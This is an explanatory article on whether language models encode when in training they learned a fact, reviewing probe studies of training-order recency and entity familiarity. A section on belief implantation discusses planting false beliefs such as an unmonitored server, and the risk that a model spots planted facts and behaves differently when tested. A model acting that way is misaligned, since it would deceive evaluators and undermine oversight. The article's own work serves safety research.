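# Whether language models can tell which facts they learned late in training

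## What would it take for a model to know when it learned a fact?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It learns facts during training, which happens in phases. In pretraining, the first and largest phase, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus of web pages, books and code. Developers then fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller dataset, for example to turn it into a chat assistant or to teach it about a company's products. The finished model may have learned one fact early in pretraining and another near the end of fine-tuning, but it will usually state both in the same tone. Researchers have recently begun to study whether anything inside the model marks the difference, and most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026.

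Pretraining and the kinds of fine-tuning that matter here share one mechanism. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure takes the logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next (the log-probability) and averages the negative of it over the text. The result is the loss:

loss = average of −log p(next token | the tokens before it)

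A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 contributes about 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 contributes about 4.6. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that define its computation, to lower the loss. The loss formula doesn't include time, the weights have no field for dates, and each update changes the same numbers that earlier updates set. If a trained model does carry a record of when it learned something, that record is a by-product of training.

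Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer resources. It freezes the original weights W and trains a small add-on, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. With LoRA, everything the model learned late is stored in a separate file until someone merges the add-on into the original weights. But when the model runs, both parts contribute to the same sums.

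The usual oven temperature for a cake is 350°F. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model to hold that it is 450°F. They used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), in which a language model writes thousands of varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all assume the chosen claim is true. Researchers then fine-tune the target model on these documents with a loss like that of pretraining. The resulting model was trained on recipes that gave 350°F throughout pretraining, then on documents that gave 450°F in one burst at the end.

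### Looking for a trace in the activations

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. At each token, each layer produces a long vector of numbers, its activations. In the standard description, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in a survey of research on model internals, every layer adds its own contribution to a running total:

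h(layer n) = h(layer n − 1) + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP, a small network that works on one token at a time, transforms that information and often retrieves stored facts. When the model processes the words "the best oven temperature for a cake is", whatever its weights hold about cakes can affect the next word only through the vectors it computes for these tokens. Researchers therefore search those vectors for a trace of when the model learned a fact.

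Researchers usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. It multiplies each number in the vector h by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant, giving the score w·h + b. A positive score might stand for "learned late" and a negative one for "learned early". To fit the probe, researchers collect activations for many facts whose training time they know, and adjust w and b until the scores match the labels. A cruder method averages the activations of the early facts and the late facts separately, and uses the difference between the two averages, or centroids, as the direction of lateness.

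A probe's accuracy on the facts used to fit it means little. In d dimensions, a linear classifier can separate d + 1 points in general position under any labelling, and activation vectors have thousands of dimensions. With 500 facts, a perfect score is practically guaranteed even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore test the probe on facts they held out. They have to hold out every sentence about those facts. If one sentence about cake temperature is in the fitting set and a paraphrase of it is in the test set, the probe can pass by associating ovens with "late". In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned models on batches of invented names in a known order and recovered that order with probes, which they scored only on names not used to fit them. Barez and colleagues also recommend a control task, which involves fitting a second probe to random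 labels and counting only the margin by which the real probe beats it.

The cake fact alone is therefore not enough for this test. Training a probe to detect facts learned late requires many such facts, because some must be held out to test the probe.

### Training time, event date, familiarity and truth

Even a probe that passes a test on held-out facts may be detecting something other than training time, because several properties of a fact tend to be correlated. Suppose the planted documents also claim that bakers adopted 450°F in 1920.

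| Property | 350°F | 450°F |
|---|---|---|
| When the model trained on it | Throughout pretraining | At the end, in fine-tuning |
| Date of the event described | None in particular | 1920, in the invented backstory |
| Familiarity | High, from countless recipes | None before fine-tuning, then as high as the number of documents makes it |
| Represented as true | Yes, until a successful implant displaces it | Only if the implant succeeds |

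The date of an event is separate from when a model learned about it, though the two are easy to confuse because news from last month usually enters a model late. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) identifies attention heads, which are subunits of the attention step, that help a model recall what was true in a given year. Adding to their activations changes the year-dependent answer. These heads handle dates in the world, and a model could have learned the dated facts in any order. Models may not even keep good track of where an event falls relative to the end of their training data. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) describes a test with 29 phrases about events from 2010 to 2028, where the next verb should have shifted from past tense to present or future for later events. In all four models, the past tense dominated throughout, even for events that had not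 yet happened.

Familiarity is how much the model has seen of something, regardless of when, and it leaves its own trace in the model. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, estimated how often a term occurred in the pretraining data from how well a linear map captures the model's facts about it. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) reports that a linear classifier can predict whether an entity occurred in the pretraining data at all, and that it does so best from layers just before the middle of the model. Familiarity can therefore confound studies of training order. If the planted facts appear in many fewer or many more documents than the older ones, frequency alone will separate the two groups, and a probe that detects only familiarity will appear to detect when the facts were learned.

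A model can also recognize an entity without answering questions about it correctly. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) studies Polish language models of several sizes. Even in the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the activations separated known from unknown entities. Under strict marking, that model gave correct answers for none of 42 known entities, while the 11-billion-parameter model gave correct answers for 19.

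Truth here means what the model represents as true. Researchers estimate it with a truth probe, a linear probe trained to separate statements the model represents as true from those it represents as false. A model could represent 450°F as both true and recent. Slocum and colleagues warn against confusing the two, because activations may set a planted fact apart due to some quirk of the synthetic documents, such as unusual wording, even if the model doesn't disbelieve it. The Alignment Forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that can be looked up. For example, a cake model may use 450°F in a recipe but reject it when asked to find errors in a text.

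### Decodable, used, reported

To say that a model "knows" when it learned a fact can mean at least three things, and they call for different experiments.

The weakest claim is that an outside observer can tell from a model's activations that it learned a fact late. This holds if a probe fitted on other facts labels the 450°F statement as late and is also reliable on other held-out facts. Such a probe would show that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that a layer can carry leftover information that no later layer uses. They treat probing mainly as a source of hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by intervening on the model.

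Intervention is what it takes to show that the model's own computation uses the trace. In amnesic probing, the researcher removes the component of each activation vector that lies along the probe's direction w:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Removing the lateness component leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged. If the cake model switches between the two temperatures when a user challenges it, but keeps to 450°F as firmly as to any older fact once the component is removed, that would be evidence that lateness had weakened its answer. In activation patching, the researcher copies the component from a late fact into the model's run on an early one and checks whether the model now treats the early fact like a late one. Neither method is conclusive. If removal changes nothing, the model may store the same information elsewhere, and if removal changes a lot, it may have damaged something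 else.

The cake model's activations could easily show that it learned the fact late, even if that information had no effect on its answer of 450°F. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the information a probe can decode differs from the information that affects a model's answers. The researchers studied a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features out of thousands. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13 and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped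 1%. The probe direction as a whole did affect the model's behaviour, so the finding concerns how much of such a direction can have little effect on the answers. It also comes from a single model and task.

A model can also use information that probes can barely decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), which studies image models that count objects, reports that some middle-layer activations influenced the count even though probes could barely decode it from them. In the final layers, the count was easy to decode, but the same kind of activations had no influence. So even if a linear probe found no sign that the cake fact was learned late, the model might still be using one. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies robot-control models, distinguishes "weak decodability", a correlated signal that a linear probe can extract, from "steerability",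 which requires that the model act on the signal.

The strongest claim is that the trace affects what the model says about itself. If asked when it learned the right oven temperature, the cake model would reply that it learned this late in training. But a model can use the trace without giving such a reply. Its later layers might pick up a signal that makes it abandon 450°F more readily than its older facts, and it might still answer that it learned about baking in pretraining, because that is the usual account in text about language models. Barez and colleagues call this confabulation, a fluent explanation that follows patterns in the training text but does not match the model's computation.

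The model might also have answered correctly only because 450°F clashes with nearly everything else it has learned about baking. Given a hint about planted facts, it could pick out the figure as implausible without knowing when it learned it. A convincing test would therefore include planted facts that are true or unremarkable. Barez and colleagues would also want self-reports to stay the same when the question is reworded, and to change when researchers alter the internal information that the reports supposedly describe.

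Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model to report which stage of training a name came from, and it could then do so for names left out of that extra training. A model can therefore be trained to use the signal, but the researchers say they cannot claim that models use it in ordinary operation.

### The human counterpart

Psychologists call the corresponding human ability source monitoring. *Monitoring what is real* summarises the source monitoring framework, which holds that memories carry no labels giving their origin, so people infer it from features of the memory. For example, someone who recalls the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that it came from the radio. This inference often fails even when the person still remembers the fact. *Who Said What?* notes that a person can know something without remembering the event that provided the knowledge, and *Examining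 the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* describes it as widely accepted that tasks testing memory for an item's source are harder than tasks about the item itself.

Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, applied the clinical term "source amnesia" to language models. In their example, a model described a type of animal and then cited a non-existent article as its source. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, asked six models whether a word had come from the user or from the model itself. After a delay, the models were right about 66% of the user's words and 48% of their own. This tests memory within a conversation, where the model's input still includes the record of who said what. No such record remains for a fact learned in training, so a model would need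 either a mark in its activations that works like a label or some way to infer the source from the character of the fact, as people do.

### Why it matters to researchers who implant beliefs

Some safety researchers plant false beliefs in models. They may convince a model that nobody monitors a certain server, then watch whether it misbehaves there. They may also overwrite hazardous knowledge with wrong details, or build a model with a known defect to test detection methods. This work depends on the model treating the planted claim much like its other knowledge.

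A trace that only an outside observer can decode would not disturb such a test, and might help an auditor find planted facts in a model of unknown history. A trace that the model uses is a more serious problem. The model might behave well on the supposedly unmonitored server because the trace marks the claim about the server as recently learned, and the researchers would wrongly take this as evidence of how the model behaves when unmonitored. If the model also reported the trace, the researchers would at least have a warning.

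Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise the possibility that a model that detects one implanted fact could find others from the same round of fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues similarly worry that a sufficiently intelligent model that knows about SDF could use side effects of the process to infer that certain facts may be false. The concern also extends beyond false facts. In May 2026, Anthropic described SDF on documents in line with its constitution for Claude as one of the steps it uses to align the model. A model that gave less weight to whatever it learned late from synthetic documents would also give less weight to the constitution documents.

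## Can the order in which facts were learned be read from a model's activations?

Outsiders rarely know when a given fact appeared in a released model's training, so they lack the labels needed to train a probe for lateness. Krasheninnikov and colleagues solved this by setting the order themselves. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta language model with about one billion weights, on six datasets one after another, then searched the finished model's activations for signs of the sequence. A linear probe could distinguish early names from late ones about 90% of the time. This is the main result in both the September 2025 release and the version published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

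### Six batches of unfamiliar names

The facts come from a database of notable people from 3500 BC to 2018. For each of 16,000 people, the researchers had question-and-answer pairs on six topics: gender, date of birth, date of death, region, occupation and nationality. They used four pairs per person, or 64,000 in all. They replaced each person's name with the same random alias throughout. For example, if Cleopatra became "sjdhf", the model would read the question "When was sjdhf born?" with the answer "1st century BC".

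With real names, a probe might have separated two stages only because one happened to contain more celebrities, whom the model already knew from pretraining. The string "sjdhf" did not name a person in pretraining, so the model learned whatever it associates with that person in one of the six stages.

The researchers divided the aliases into six non-overlapping groups of about 2,600 each, according to slides that Krasheninnikov and colleagues prepared in March 2026. The model trained on one group at a time, for five epochs (complete passes through the data) per group. With batches of 128 pairs, each stage took around 400 weight updates. No alias appeared again after its stage ended. The researchers kept the learning rate, which scales the updates, constant throughout. They also reset the optimizer, the algorithm that computes the updates, between stages, so only the weights carried over.

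This design controls for several properties that could be confused with training time. The questions in every stage are of the same kinds and come from the same database, so event dates should not distinguish the stages. Each alias appears in four pairs, and the model trains on each pair five times, so exposure is equal across aliases. Because the aliases are new, none of the datasets contradicts what the model learned in pretraining.

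The remaining difference between the stages is that the model may have partly forgotten the first aliases by the end of the sixth stage, and may therefore predict text about them less well. *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* reports that a linear map recovered prediction quality from the same model's activations, and suggests that this difference could explain the whole effect. In separate experiments, Krasheninnikov's team matched the stages on measures of confidence, and most of the signal remained.

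### Comparing like with like

To collect activations, the researchers asked the model about each alias in wording that did not appear in fine-tuning. They used four questions, one at a time, including "What does sjdhf mean?" and "Who is sjdhf?" Each prompt stops just before the answer, which the model couldn't have learned because the training data never link an alias to a real name. A probe is therefore unlikely to be picking up a phrase or an answer that the model was trained on in one particular stage.

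Every alias is also three tokens long, so every version of a question has the same number of tokens and the alias always occupies the same positions. If the lengths varied, the ninth token might be the end of one alias but the word "mean" after a shorter one, and any comparison at that position would mix the effect of the word with the effect of training order. The researchers recorded the activation vector after each of the model's 16 layers at each token, which gives 240 vectors per alias for a 15-token question.

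The opening words of the prompt provide a check on the probes. In this kind of model, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. At "What does", the alias has not yet appeared, so the activations are identical for all 16,000 people and no probe can do better than chance.

### How six averages give an axis

In the first analysis, the researchers chose one layer, one token position and one question, then averaged the vectors of all the aliases from each stage k to get a centroid c(k).

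Individual vectors differ mostly for reasons unrelated to training order, such as the letters in the alias. Averaging 2,600 of them reduces this random variation to about a fiftieth, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of vectors averaged. A small shift shared by all the aliases from one training stage can then show up.

The researchers then drew an axis through the first and last centroids and measured how far along it each centroid lies:

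u = (c(1) − c(6)) / ‖c(1) − c(6)‖

position of stage k = c(k) · u

Here is the same calculation with three stages and two dimensions. Let the centroids be (4, 1), (3, 2) and (0, −2), in order of training. The vector from the third to the first is (4, 3). Its length is 5, so the unit vector is (0.8, 0.6). The positions are:

- stage 1: 4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.8
- stage 2: 3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.6
- stage 3: 0 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = −1.2

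The positions fall steadily from the first stage to the last, so the axis preserves the training order. The second coordinate alone (1, 2, −2) would have put the stages in the wrong order. The axis would also have given the wrong order if the middle centroid had been at (5, 2), because its position would have been 5.2, beyond that of the first stage.

The axis is defined as running from the first stage to the last, so those two always come out in the right order, and only the four stages between them provide evidence. If training order had no influence on the activations, those four would fall in the right sequence one time in 24. Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the procedure in four independent fine-tuning runs, each with its own aliases, and the six centroids fell in the right order in all four. The probability of this happening by chance is about one in 330,000.

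They averaged eight difference vectors, from two of the runs and four test questions, into a single axis and projected all four runs onto it. This axis put the stages in order even in the two runs that weren't used to compute it.

Axes through other pairs of centroids give nearly the same ordering. The axis through stages 3 and 5 puts all six centroids in order, and so does the axis through stages 5 and 6, even though it uses no information about the four earlier datasets. Only the axes through stages 1 and 2 and through stages 2 and 3 misplace any centroids, and they misplace a few neighbouring ones in several runs. The early centroids are closer together than the recent ones, so noise has more effect on the direction of an axis between them.

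Each run's centroids form an almost straight line in the published plot, but this is true only of the plane shown. When the researchers chose the plane that best fits the six centroids of a single run, they found a slight curve. The main direction accounted for 72% of the variation among the centroids, and the second for 10%.

Retraining the model on an old dataset moves that dataset's centroid to the recent end of the axis, which suggests that the last exposure matters more than the first. The ordering alone does not establish what the axis represents. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say the ICLR paper also includes a mechanistic study of what it encodes.

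### Dating a single name

Activations averaged over thousands of names could follow the order of training perfectly even if nobody could tell from one name's activations when the model learned it. This could happen if individual names vary much more than the averages differ. The researchers therefore fitted probes to single names.

They used logistic regression, which turns the linear score of a vector into a probability:

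p(late) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

For each pair of stages, they fitted w and b on 80% of the aliases and tested the probe on the other 20%, repeating this over five splits. The language model had trained on all of the aliases, including those held out from the probe. The average accuracies at the last token of the prompt in layer 13 were as follows.

| | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Stage 6 |
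|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stage 1** | 52% | 59% | 71% | 84% | 91% |
| **Stage 2** | | 53% | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| **Stage 3** | | | 55% | 73% | 85% |
| **Stage 4** | | | | 62% | 78% |
| **Stage 5** | | | | | 62% |

The probe's accuracy rises with the distance between the stages, and it is also higher for more recent stages. Stages 1 and 4 are as far apart in training as stages 3 and 6, but the probe scored 71% on the older pair and 85% on the newer one. For stages 1 and 2, it did little better than chance. In a summary of the work, Krasheninnikov and colleagues report a maximum accuracy of 95% for distinguishing early from late data.

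The low scores for neighbouring stages probably understate what the activations contain. If the probe's scores for two stages follow bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 91% means that the centres of the curves are about 2.7 standard deviations apart. An accuracy of 62% corresponds to 0.6 standard deviations, and 52% to 0.1. The five steps from stage 1 to stage 6 then add up to only 1.7, but the direct distance is 2.7. The steps can't add up to less than the direct distance, so the probes for neighbouring stages must have missed some of the difference. Each probe had about 2,000 weights fitted to some 4,200 names, and a faint difference is hard to find with so few examples.

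Probe accuracy may depend on the amount of training between two facts rather than the number of boundaries between datasets. Earlier results with two datasets fit this reading. In *Language models’ activations linearly encode training-order recency*, a 2025 workshop version of the study, probes reached 90% after two stages, which are necessarily adjacent. In the later paper's two-stage experiments, each dataset has 8,000 names, which gives the probe three times as many examples, and about 1,250 updates per stage separate the early names from the late ones.

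The researchers found a similar pattern when they compared the directions of the probes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The probe for stage 1 against stage 6 had a similarity of 0.90 with the probe for stage 2 against stage 6, so these two found practically the same direction. But the probe for stages 1 and 2 had a similarity of only 0.07 with the one for stages 5 and 6, and −0.31 with the one for stages 2 and 3. The last value may be negative because any accidental peculiarity of the names in stage 2 would mark them as late in the comparison with stage 1 and as early in the comparison with stage 3. A single direction therefore describes long spans of training well, but the evidence for one within short spans is weak.

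The probe's 91% accuracy comes from a test with equal numbers of early and late names. Its flags would be less reliable in a collection where late names are rare. If 1 name in 100 were late and the probe misclassified 9% of each kind, then among 10,000 names it would correctly flag 91 of the 100 late ones but also flag 891 early ones. Only about 1 in 11 flagged names would be late.

### Where the signal is, and how small it is

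Probes did best in layers 8 to 16, the upper half of the model, at the last token of the alias and the last token before the answer. They detected no signal until after the first tokens of the alias. This makes sense because many aliases share their first token, so the model can't identify a name until it has processed more of it. The signal is strongest where the model would be recalling what it learned about the name, which it has to do by the last token to begin its answer.

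The information about training order is nevertheless a small part of the activations. The plane that best fits the six centroids contains only 1.13% of the total variation between names in the activations at that position. That is still more than the roughly 0.1% that any plane would contain if the variation were spread evenly over all 2,048 dimensions of the model's vectors.

Common methods of exploring activations would therefore miss it. In the two-stage version, the researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. The top two directions accounted for less than 13% of the variation, and early and late names overlapped completely along them. Cosine similarity didn't separate the two groups either. At the last token, it averaged 0.52 between two early names, 0.41 between two late names, and 0.46 between an early and a late name.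 Late names were thus more similar on average to early names than to each other, because their activations are more spread out.

Even along the line from the first centroid to the last, the stages overlap substantially. Logistic regression separates them better because it can use other directions. If the activations also vary along that line for some unrelated reason, it can tilt its direction to avoid the unrelated variation, though this also narrows the gap between the averages. The study's accuracy figures come from probes fitted this way, and measuring a name's position along the line between the centroids would be less reliable.

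### Ruling out accidents

Probe accuracy fell to 50%, or chance, in three checks. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned the model on all six datasets mixed together from the start, so the names and facts were the same but no dataset came before another. The probe would still have scored above chance if the aliases in one dataset had been easier to recognize or its people more alike. The second check used activations from the original model before any fine-tuning, and its result shows that the letter strings alone do not reveal the training stage. The third was a control task with shuffled labels.

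The effect also survived changes to the method:

- **Other models.** Three sizes of Qwen2.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights, showed the same effect.
- **LoRA.** Probes reached about 85% for first against last stage in Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion weights. The researchers trained one LoRA add-on through all the stages. If they had used a new one for each stage, the probe might have been detecting separate add-ons.
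- **More natural text.** In a second version of the data, aliases are phrases such as "prickly cyan mouse", and the six question templates give way to over 17,000 variants, many of them ordinary statements. Accuracy for first against last stage was lower, at around 80%.
- **No repetition.** The researchers wrote 20 different examples per person instead of four and let the model read each one once. The accuracy was the same as with the more natural text read five times.

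The last result matters most for ordinary training, where models see much of their data only once. If the signal had depended on five passes through the same sentences, it could have been a side effect of rote memorization. The drop to 80% with natural text is harder to interpret, because the names and the sentence patterns changed together. Words like "mouse" have their own associations and recur in many aliases, so the model has to learn each combination of words. Varied sentences may also make each fact harder to learn.

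### Why would independent runs agree?

The lines of centroids from the four runs were roughly parallel, even though the runs used different random aliases and two of them used the natural phrases. Krasheninnikov and colleagues infer that the direction probably existed in Llama-3.2-1B before fine-tuning, because if fine-tuning had created it, each run should have produced a different direction. They would not expect parallel lines in models trained from scratch on different data.

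Part of the visual agreement comes from how the researchers drew the plot. The horizontal axis is the training-order axis that the runs share, and the vertical axis, chosen from the remaining variation, keeps the runs visibly apart. Differences between runs in the other dimensions do not appear. Better evidence comes from directly comparing probes from two runs with different aliases and different test questions. At the last token of the prompt, their cosine similarity was 0.53. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a similarity of about plus or minus 0.02, and when the researchers trained one of the probes on random labels, the similarities dropped to zero. The two runs clearly share something, but 0.53 corresponds to an angle of 58 degrees, which leaves plenty of room for features specific to each run.

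The runs might also agree even if the model had no direction for recency before fine-tuning. They all started from identical weights, used the same settings and trained on the same kind of fact. Early updates depend heavily on the starting weights, so they could push the activations for newly learned names in a similar direction each time. The parallel lines would then be a consistent side effect of fine-tuning this model. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on models with different pretraining, or show that a model already uses the direction before fine-tuning.

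### Names and facts

In the main experiments, the model learns a name and all the facts about it in the same training stage. The probe could therefore be detecting when the model learned the name, not when it learned a particular fact. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this by including every person in both stages of a two-stage run, with different questions in each. The model might first learn when one person was born and later what that person did, but learn these in the opposite order for someone else. The name alone therefore did not indicate which stage a question came from. This time, the researchers used the exact training questions as prompts, which should make the task easier.

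Accuracy fell to about 60%, and the remaining signal disappeared when the authors went on to train the model on all the data mixed together. The signal for names weakened under the same training but survived. They conclude that the model's record of when it met a name probably differs from its weak record of individual training examples.

The study has other limitations. No model had more than eight billion weights, and the researchers describe their data as relatively toy. The training stages were also unusually clean, each with hundreds of consecutive updates on only one set of names. Real fine-tuning data often mix new material with material the model has already learned.

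The difference between names and facts may matter most for a planted belief like the 450°F oven temperature. The model read about cakes and ovens throughout pretraining, and only the number is new. This is more like the experiment in which people occur in both stages than the one with unfamiliar names, so we can't assume the 91% figure applies to such a fact. An invented company or person that the model had never read about before fine-tuning would be closer to the experiment with unfamiliar names.

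## What does the training-order signal measure?

Llama-3.2-1B has had the least time to forget the names it was trained on last, so an axis that orders the six stages could reflect familiarity or confidence instead of time. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied the training to distinguish some of these interpretations. They trained the model again on one old dataset, made one stage three times as long, and added many passes through all the data mixed together. The table compares the resulting centroids with what each interpretation predicts.

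| Reading of the axis | Six equal stages | Retraining on an old stage | 15 epochs instead of 5 | 30 more epochs on mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of first exposure | In order | No change | No change | No change |
| Time of latest exposure | In order | That stage moves to the recent end | No change | Differences disappear |
| Amount of training | No order | That stage moves to the recent end | That stage moves further along | No order |
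| Familiarity or confidence that fades | In order | That stage moves to the recent end | That stage moves further along | Differences disappear |
| **Result** | In order | That stage moves to the recent end | That stage moves further along | Differences shrink but persist |

### Retraining and extra training

For the retraining test, the researchers fine-tuned the model on one of the six datasets again after the sixth stage. That dataset's centroid moved to the recent end of the axis. Retraining can't change when a name first appeared in training, so the axis does not measure time of first exposure.

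The retrained dataset had also received more total training than the other five, so this test alone doesn't separate the effect of how recently the model saw the data from the effect of how much it trained on it. The amount does matter, because when the researchers trained on one dataset for 15 epochs instead of 5, its centroid moved further toward the recent end, widening the gap to the stage before it. The six centroids stayed in order, though the researchers expect that a large enough imbalance, such as a 30-epoch stage followed by a 3-epoch one, would reverse some of them. But amount can't be the whole explanation, because all six stages in the main experiment were equally long and their centroids still came out in order.

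A trace that grows with every exposure and fades during later training would produce most of these results. Suppose that each stage adds 32 units to the trace of its own names and that every later stage halves that trace. After six stages, the traces are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and a name the model has never seen has a trace of 0. The recent stages are further apart than the old ones, as in the real data. If the model then retrains on stage 2, all the traces halve and stage 2 gains another 32 units, which brings it to 33.

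One side effect of retraining doesn't fit this explanation. The datasets that originally followed the retrained one sometimes moved with it, and their order reversed, as happened after retraining on stage 2. The model had not seen their names during retraining, so their relative recency had not changed. In another context, the researchers mention earlier work in which models trained on repeating data regained some of their performance on it just before seeing it again. Perhaps retraining on stage 2 also brings the weights closer to the state in which the model learned stage 3.

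### From known and unknown to early and late

In the numerical example, stage 1 is closer to a name the model has never seen than to stage 3. The researchers found a similar pattern when they tracked the centroids during training. After each stage, the newest dataset lay at one end of the axis, the datasets the model had not yet trained on lay at the other, and the older datasets fell in between. From the end of stage 4 onwards, the first dataset was indistinguishable on this axis from the datasets still to come.

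The information was still there in another direction. The researchers built a second axis from the difference between the centroid of the sixth dataset, which the model had not yet trained on, and the centroid of the first, which it had. They averaged this difference over all the checkpoints before the sixth stage. The second axis always separated seen from unseen names, which was all the researchers had built it to do, but it also put the stages in training order.

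This connects the result to earlier research on how models recognize names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the cases in between. They then used sparse autoencoders to split the activations at the last token of each name into features, and scored each feature by how selectively it was active:

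separation score = share of known entities with the feature active − share of unknown entities with the feature active

Some features scored high for all four types of entity. One was active on "Yellow Submarine" as a Beatles song, and its counterpart for unknown entities was active on "Turquoise Submarine". The best features were in the middle layers. The researchers also tried the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the features for unknown entities were active on these more often.

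The features affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues added the "unknown" feature to the smaller chat model's activations, the model declined nearly every question about unfamiliar entities and could even refuse to discuss a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" feature led it to invent details about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The "unknown" feature also reduced attention to the entity's name in the heads that normally retrieve facts about the entity. The "unknown" feature had a smaller effect when the researchers asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew the entity.

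Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest two ways the findings could describe the same signal. The distinction between known and unknown could be a coarse version of a finer record of training order, or both could reflect some notion of confidence. A third possibility is that familiarity is the more basic signal, and training order shows up only because older names have become less familiar. This would help to explain why independent runs share a direction. Ferrando's team found their features with autoencoders trained on the base model, before chat fine-tuning, so a familiarity direction already exists after pretraining. New aliases would start at its unknown end and move along it as the model trains on them. If familiarity is the more basic signal, the model also already uses part of the training-order signal, at least to determine whether it answers.

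It seems that a familiarity signal could order six datasets only if it came in degrees. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested whether it does on 1,200 real Polish people and places, from the obscure to the famous, and 240 invented ones. In all four model families, probes separated the real from the invented. In the two families adapted to Polish, the probe's score also rose with the entity's Wikipedia page views, with average rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match. In the other two families, Gemma-4 and Qwen3, the correlation was at most 0.11. Further pretraining on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another. Familiarity can therefore come in degrees, but in some models it is close to a yes-or-no signal for the same entities.

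Even a yes-or-no signal could put the averages in order, however. Suppose that the model either recognizes an alias or doesn't, and that it still recognizes a fraction p(k) of the aliases from stage k. The centroid of that stage is then

c(k) = p(k) × m(recognized) + (1 − p(k)) × m(unrecognized)

where the two m's are the average activations of recognized and unrecognized names. Whatever the values of p(k), all six centroids lie on the straight line between these two points. If the model has forgotten more of the older names, they also lie in training order. To tell this apart from a graded signal, researchers would have to check whether single names from the middle stages fall between the extremes or split into two clumps.

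Ferrando and colleagues classified entities by whether the model answered correctly, while Krasheninnikov's team classified names by whether the model had trained on them. The two criteria can give different results, as with the small Polish model that recognized entities without answering correctly about them. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* also reports that the familiarity signal distinguished famous real athletes from obscure real ones in at least 97% of pairwise comparisons, so it doesn't depend on names that look invented. Ferrando's and Krasheninnikov's groups both ran experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, so a direct test would be to fine-tune that model in stages and see whether the existing familiarity features alone recover the order.

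### Matching names on confidence

If a model predicts more confidently after a name it has trained on recently, a probe that appears to detect training order could be detecting only that confidence. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this on a model fine-tuned in two stages. They compared names from the first stage with names from the second that matched them on measurable side effects of training.

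The researchers computed six statistics of the activation vector at a given token: its length, its largest entry, and the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of its entries. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis measures how heavy its tails are. They computed another seven statistics from the model's output at the same token. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. One statistic was the entropy of the probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The other six described the logits: their largest value, their overall size, and the same four summary statistics.

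To balance the data on the six activation statistics, they divided the range of each statistic into bins. Each combination of six bins, one per statistic, forms a cell. In each cell that contained both early and late names, they kept equal numbers of the two. For example, from a cell with 12 late names and 5 early ones, they would discard 7 late ones. Early and late names then have nearly the same distribution of the six statistics, including combinations such as a long vector with heavy tails. They balanced the seven output statistics the same way in a separate run.

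Balancing discards a lot of data, which alone would lower a probe's accuracy, so the researchers compared each balanced probe with one trained on a random sample of the same size. They scored both on the same held-out names. With 15 bins per statistic, six statistics give over 11 million cells for only 12,800 names, so many names have no match. Using fewer bins keeps more names, but names in the same cell can differ more. The researchers tried between 5 and 75 bins per statistic.

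Balancing the activation statistics lowered probe accuracy more than random sampling did at only two or three of the last ten token positions. Balancing the output statistics did so at two of the same positions, by a larger margin. At most positions, the balanced probes' accuracy remained far above chance.

The length of the activation vector is one such statistic, and it explains little of the probes' accuracy. At the last token, vectors for late names were about 4.5% longer on average than those for early names. If the lengths follow bell curves, a classifier using length alone would be about 62% accurate, far below the probes' 90%. Two tokens earlier, early and late names had the same average length, 11.31, and probes still reached about 70%.

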